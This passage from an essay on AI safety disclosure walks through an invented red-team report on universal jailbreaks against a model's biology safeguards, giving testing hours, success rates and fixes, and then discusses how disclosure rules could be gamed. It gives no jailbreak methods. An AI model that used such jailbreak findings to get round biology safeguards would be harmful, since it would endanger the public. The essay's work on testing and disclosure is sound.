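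> Larkfield AI hired two outside firms to look for universal jailbreaks in the biology safeguards of its model Heron 3. They tested the version that Larkfield later released, with all safeguards on. Six testers worked a total of 480 hours for a fixed fee, and four of them had broken similar safeguards before. They could see which safeguard had blocked each request, and Larkfield did not suspend their accounts. A method counted as universal if it got usable help on at least 15 of 20 dangerous requests that the testers had not seen. Two outside biologists graded the answers separately and agreed on 94% of them. The testers found one universal jailbreak after 310 hours, and three narrower methods that worked on between 2 and 6 of the 20 requests. The same team had needed 45 hours to find a universal jailbreak of Heron 2. Larkfield blocked the universal jailbreak nine days after learning of it.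 The testers then spent another 60 hours rewording it, and their best version worked on 1 of 20 new requests. The fix raised the share of ordinary biology questions blocked by mistake from 0.8% to 1.1%. Larkfield also fixed two of the narrower methods, but released the model with the third still working. Larkfield is withholding the methods, the requests and the design of its classifiers. The National AI Testing Institute has seen them all, repeated the final test and published its own statement that this account is accurate. These results apply only until Larkfield next changes the biology classifier.

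The disclosure takes up less than a page, but readers can use it to assess the safeguards. At 40 hours a week, 310 hours is nearly eight weeks of work for one person, and about seven times as long as the same team needed for Heron 2. This suggests the safeguards improved, although the team found only one universal jailbreak, so luck may have played a large part. Someone who thinks biology safeguards should withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack can point out that these did not.

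Readers can also judge how well the fix worked. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence, so the reworded jailbreak might still be dangerous. The small rise in mistaken blocks shows that Larkfield didn't solve the problem by refusing most questions about biology.

An attacker would learn much less from the disclosure, which leaves out what kind of trick worked, which subjects it worked on and how the classifiers detect it. The riskiest part is the admission that one narrow method still works, but a determined attacker would assume that some method works on any model. That admission would also matter most to a hospital or laboratory deciding whether to add its own protections.

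Larkfield could have written, just as truthfully, that outside experts had tested Heron 3 extensively and that the company had fixed the most serious problem they found. Readers then couldn't have told whether the testers had worked for 480 hours or five.

### Could a duty to disclose backfire?

A law that requires companies to publish only the number of jailbreaks they find could penalize those that look hardest for them. Suppose two companies have equally weak safeguards, and skilled testers find an average of one jailbreak for every 200 hours of work. A company that pays for 1,000 hours of testing would find about five. One that pays for 50 hours has about a 78% chance of finding none, so it would probably look safer.

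Companies have some reason to fear that disclosure will be used against them. The Next Web put Anthropic's admission about contractors' traffic in a headline, and California's law penalises false statements but usually not silence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to test less, or to record less of what it finds.

The best protection is to require companies to publish how much testing they did alongside the results, so that readers can see that finding nothing in 50 hours is weak evidence of safety. Regulators could also treat a failure more leniently if the company reports it before outsiders discover it. Grading schemes can reward candour too. Under the scoring that Staufer and colleagues used, a company that admitted nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for that item.

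The other danger is rewarding paperwork. Earlier editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies credit for uninformative descriptions, such as saying that a language model was capable of "text generation". Wan and colleagues have since tightened the rule. In the 2025 edition, scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw their initial marks and responded, so a score partly reflects how much staff time a company spends on the index. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report.

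More forms could also take time away from testing, especially at small firms. Staufer and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their own proposal, and one expert they interviewed said that time spent on an evaluation is often hard to measure when the work is chaotic. But a company can ask its testers to log their hours, and it needs to record successful jailbreaks anyway to fix them. Specific questions also reduce the work, since a company can answer "How many hours did the testers work?" with one number but might answer "Describe your red-teaming" with several pages of reassurance.

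Companies could still game the number by hiring inexperienced people to fill the hours, so the invented disclosure includes how long the same team took to break the previous model.
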